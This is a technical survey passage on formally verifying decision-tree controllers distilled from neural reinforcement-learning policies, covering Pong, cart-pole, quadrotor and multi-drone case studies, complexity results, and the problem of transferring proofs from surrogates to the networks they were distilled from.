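Slanted boundaries are a disadvantage for a verifier that stores only boxes. An axis-aligned test splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. The oblique test x + y > 1 splits the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1 into two triangles, and the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square. The verifier would therefore continue with two full squares instead of two halves. It could store more complicated shapes instead, but each step would take more computation. An oblique tree may therefore be harder to follow through time than an axis-aligned tree, even if it has far fewer leaves.

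### What has been proved for plain trees

Bastani and colleagues produced the proofs that are usually used as a baseline. For the 769-node Pong tree, they measured how far the inputs can move from a given state before the action changes. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The same measurement took 36 to 40 seconds per state for the 7,967-node tree fitted by plain DAgger. Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. They ran Reluplex on a separate network with the same seven inputs, since the tree's teacher played from pixels.

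"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves a closed-loop property for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent: a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the controller never loses. The tree had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, which allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Z3 verified the property in less than five seconds.

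Z3 first found a counterexample. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved the property with either change.

On cart-pole, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for ten steps under linearised physics. A tree with a single test got a perfect score on this task. If Z3 was verifying that tree, it had only 1,024 sequences of test outcomes to consider over the ten steps.

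They also proved that a cart-pole tree with linear leaves brings the system to rest from any state in which no variable is off by more than 0.03. For this proof they had to copy a classical controller, because a neural controller can earn full reward by keeping the pole up without ever bringing it to rest. The proof analyses only the leaf around the rest position, using the part of its rule's stable region that lies inside the leaf's box. In general this isn't quite enough, because the system could leave the box on its way to rest and come under another leaf's rule. The proof needs an invariant set that fits inside the box.

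### Trees in continuous time

The proofs for simplified Pong and for ten steps of cart-pole check the system only at the moments when the controller acts. A drone could leave its safety corridor and return between two such moments. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that also covers the time between decisions. It splits the current set of states at the tree's tests, then encloses every state that each piece passes through until the next decision. It represents the motion with polynomials plus an error margin, and the splits with boxes.

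Researchers distilled a neural quadrotor controller into a tree with 177 nodes, using only 500 recorded samples, and proved that the tree keeps the quadrotor in its corridor until it reaches the goal. Their paper gives the proof time as 84 seconds in a table and 6.5 minutes in the text. An earlier proof for the neural controller had to divide the start states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree's proof was faster by either figure, though the two proofs used different methods.

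For a five-node cart-pole tree, the computed region eventually stopped growing, which proves that the pole's angle stays within 0.06 radians forever. Neither the tree nor this part of the proof uses the cart's position, so the cart may roll any distance.

Schilling and colleagues also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps and undecidable over unlimited time. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them. Undecidable means that no algorithm can settle every case. Both results hold even if the physics only adds the action to the state. The proof uses the state variables as a computer's memory and the tree as its program, so the difficulty comes from running the tree in a loop with the physics.

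In one group's experience, the size of the tree matters less for verification than how often the set of reachable states straddles a decision boundary. An attempt to verify a controller for a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down failed.

### How much a ten-step proof is worth

Recent work suggests that a ten-step proof is weak evidence about a whole episode. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) follow boxes of states through a tree and discard any box that lies inside another with the same action. They used VIPER to distill 21 cart-pole trees with up to 128 leaves and tried to prove that the pole and cart stay within their limits for 200 steps, but none of the trees passed. Sampling 100 million start states found real failures for 20 of them, so those verdicts were not false alarms.

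Three of the 21 trees earned at least 490 of the possible 500 points, and all three passed a ten-step check. One of these, a depth-10 tree, failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss those failures.

König and colleagues then took trees trained directly by reinforcement learning and trained them further, using the verifier's counterexamples as starting points. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, while the return fell from 496 to 423. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Cart-pole controllers switch actions constantly, so the boxes break into many pieces. On the continuous version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start state, compared with 46 when the extra training did not use the counterexamples.

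The cart-pole proofs for the hard mixtures of Vasić and colleagues also cover only ten steps, and some took minutes. It isn't known how verification would go over 200 steps.

### The claim of linear-time verification

Paleja and colleagues state that their ICCTs can be verified in linear time, while verifying a neural network is NP-complete at best. Their argument concerns questions about the controller's output at a single moment, such as whether a car ever accelerates hard when a pedestrian is within five metres.

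For a tree with n nodes and d inputs, one pass through the tree gives the box of every leaf, in time proportional to n·d. To find the smallest change to an input x that pushes the output outside a permitted range, the verifier measures the distance from x to each leaf with a forbidden output. If every input may change by up to r, the distance to a box is the largest gap along any single input, so

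r* = min over forbidden leaves of (max over inputs of the gap).

The published formula instead takes the minimum over the inputs as well. Suppose x = (0.2, 0.5) and a forbidden leaf covers all states whose first input exceeds 0.6. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, so r* is 0.4. The published formula gives 0, which would mean that the controller has no safety margin at all. The corrected formula takes no longer to compute, so the claim survives. (Bastani and colleagues find the same distance with a linear program for each leaf. They print "max" where they mean "min".)

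Linear rules at the leaves add little work, because a linear function reaches its extremes at the corners of a box. If a leaf's main-engine command is 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the angle lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the command lies between −0.01 and 0.41. With oblique tests or a hard gate, the leaves are no longer boxes, and the verifier has to solve a linear program for each one, which takes longer but remains manageable.

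None of this carries over to the closed loop. ICCTs with constant leaves are plain axis-aligned trees, so the hardness result of Schilling and colleagues applies to them. Checking a property of such a tree's output at a single step is easy, but verifying how the controlled system behaves over time can be extremely hard.

The same limit applies to the theoretical comparison in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which covers how hard it is to answer questions about one decision when all the inputs are true or false. Finding the fewest inputs that must change to flip the output takes polynomial time for a tree or a linear model, but is NP-complete for a neural network. Finding the smallest set of inputs that already settles the output is easy for a linear model and hard for a tree, and the reverse holds for counting the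 input combinations that lead to a given output.

Kohler and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the computation needed to verify networks grows exponentially. The theorem is weaker, since it rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ, as most researchers believe. In their own test on small networks, with 500 random one-step queries per task, verification time did rise steeply with network size. Neither study covers mixtures, soft trees or behaviour over time.

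### Soft trees and tools for sigmoid networks

Many neural networks also use sigmoids, so verifiers for those networks might suit soft trees. Verisig, the tool behind the earlier quadrotor proof, relies on the fact that a sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). This lets it pass the network and the physics together to a program that computes reachable states.

Soft trees should fit this approach in principle, but they multiply sigmoids along each path, whereas a standard network adds them, and careless treatment of the products gives loose bounds. Suppose a node has two leaves with values 3 and 2, and the probability p of the first leaf lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which lies between 2.4 and 2.6. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 1.2 to 1.8 for the first and 0.8 to 1.2 for the second, which add up to a range of 2.0 to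 3.0. This range is five times as wide as the true one, and the excess grows over ten steps.

Sharp nodes are the other difficulty. If w·x − b runs from −0.5 to 0.5 over a set of states, a node with α = 1 has a probability between 0.38 and 0.62. With α = 10, the probability runs from 0.007 to 0.993, so the set contains some states that go almost entirely left and others that go almost entirely right. The verifier then has to split the set, as it would for a hard tree, and still has to handle the sigmoids.

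There seems to be no published closed-loop proof for a soft-tree controller, even from 2025 or 2026. *VESPA*, for instance, verifies only hard trees. A controller that always follows the more probable branch would avoid the problem, but it is an oblique tree, so its output is no longer smooth.

A soft mixture of expert trees is also awkward to verify. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) verifies controllers that add up the outputs of many trees, using Veritas, a solver built for such sums. In a soft mixture, each tree's contribution also depends on a gate weight that changes with the state, so Veritas could not handle the mixture without changes.

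### Programs with memory and loops

A verifier can treat a program's memory as part of the state. The train controller with "approach" and "brake" modes needs one extra variable with two values, and a PID rule needs a variable for each past reading it uses. If the program has no loops, the verifier can then unroll it over time in the same way as a tree.

A loop whose length depends on the state can't be unrolled in advance. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and that each pass preserves. Suppose the train brakes at a constant rate b until it stops, with position x and speed v. In a step of length h, the speed falls by bh and the position grows by vh − bh²/2. Putting these into the expression x + v²/(2b) shows that its value doesn't change:

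x + vh − bh²/2 + (v − bh)²/(2b) = x + v²/(2b).

The train therefore stops at exactly this position, however many steps the braking takes. At 5 metres per second and b = 0.5, it stops 25 metres after the brakes come on. With steps of a tenth of a second, proving this by unrolling would take 100 steps for each starting speed or range of speeds.

A proof for the whole program needs a condition for each mode, and each switch must lead into a state that satisfies the next mode's condition. In "approach" mode, the condition could be that the train is before the beacon and within its speed limit. Finding such conditions is the hard part. Zhu and colleagues automated the search for polynomial invariants of linear rules, but their programs have no memory or loops.

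### When a proof about the surrogate covers the teacher

A proof about a surrogate applies directly to the deployed system only if the surrogate is the controller. If the network stays in control, the proof also needs a bound on the gap between the two. In the simplified Pong counterexample, the tree could miss the ball from a starting point where the network it was copied from did not. In other cases, the network could fail where the tree does not.

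For continuous commands, a bound on the difference between the network's command and the surrogate's can be enough to show that the surrogate's invariant also holds for the network. Suppose the system is s′ = s + 0.1u, the surrogate is u = −s, and the two commands never differ by more than δ. Under the network, s′ = 0.9s + 0.1e, where e is the network's command minus the surrogate's. If |s| ≤ 1, then |s′| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1δ, so the set |s| ≤ 1 is invariant for the network too as long as δ ≤ 1.

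The error bound must hold for every state in the set, so someone has to prove it about the network. This one-step property is usually easier to prove than a closed-loop one. An average error can't replace the bound. For example, the average errors that Gjærum and colleagues report for their docking tree don't show how large the worst error is.

When actions are discrete, a disagreement between "left" and "right" can't be treated as a small error. The verifier would have to allow for both actions wherever the neural controller and its distilled version might disagree, or else rely on such disagreements being rare.

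*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) takes the statistical approach. It distils networks that steer a team of drones as they exchange messages and capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then checks the resulting decision trees. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model. PRISM also computes how likely each outcome is.

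| Drones | Fidelity | Total verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 97.9% | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 96.8% | 3 hours 46 minutes |

With five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The model captured all the targets only 43.8% of the time, when 50% was required, and it did not divide roles among the drones often enough. High fidelity depended on hand-designed inputs, since trees fitted to the raw observations reached only 78.2% fidelity.

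These figures are less certain than the word "verification" suggests. PRISM examines only two drones at a time, and the behaviour of the others comes from statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. The paper estimates that errors in those statistics could raise the collision probability for seven drones by as much as 1.68 percentage points. That increase alone would exceed the 1% limit, although the paper says the total would still be well below it.

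The paper also derives a bound for transferring results to the networks. If tree and network disagree on a share ε of states, an episode of H steps contains on average Hε disagreements, so the probability of a collision can rise by at most Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound on added risk to fall below one percentage point, fidelity would have to exceed 99.995%.

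The paper therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. For the safety properties it reports, the results differed from the model's by at most 0.6 percentage points. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, 4.4 points more than the model predicted for the trees. The simulations are good evidence about the networks under similar starting conditions, but they are not proofs. Flying the trees themselves would remove the need to transfer the model's results to the networks. It would perhaps lower the rate of full captures by four points, and the model would still rely on estimates of the other drones' behaviour.
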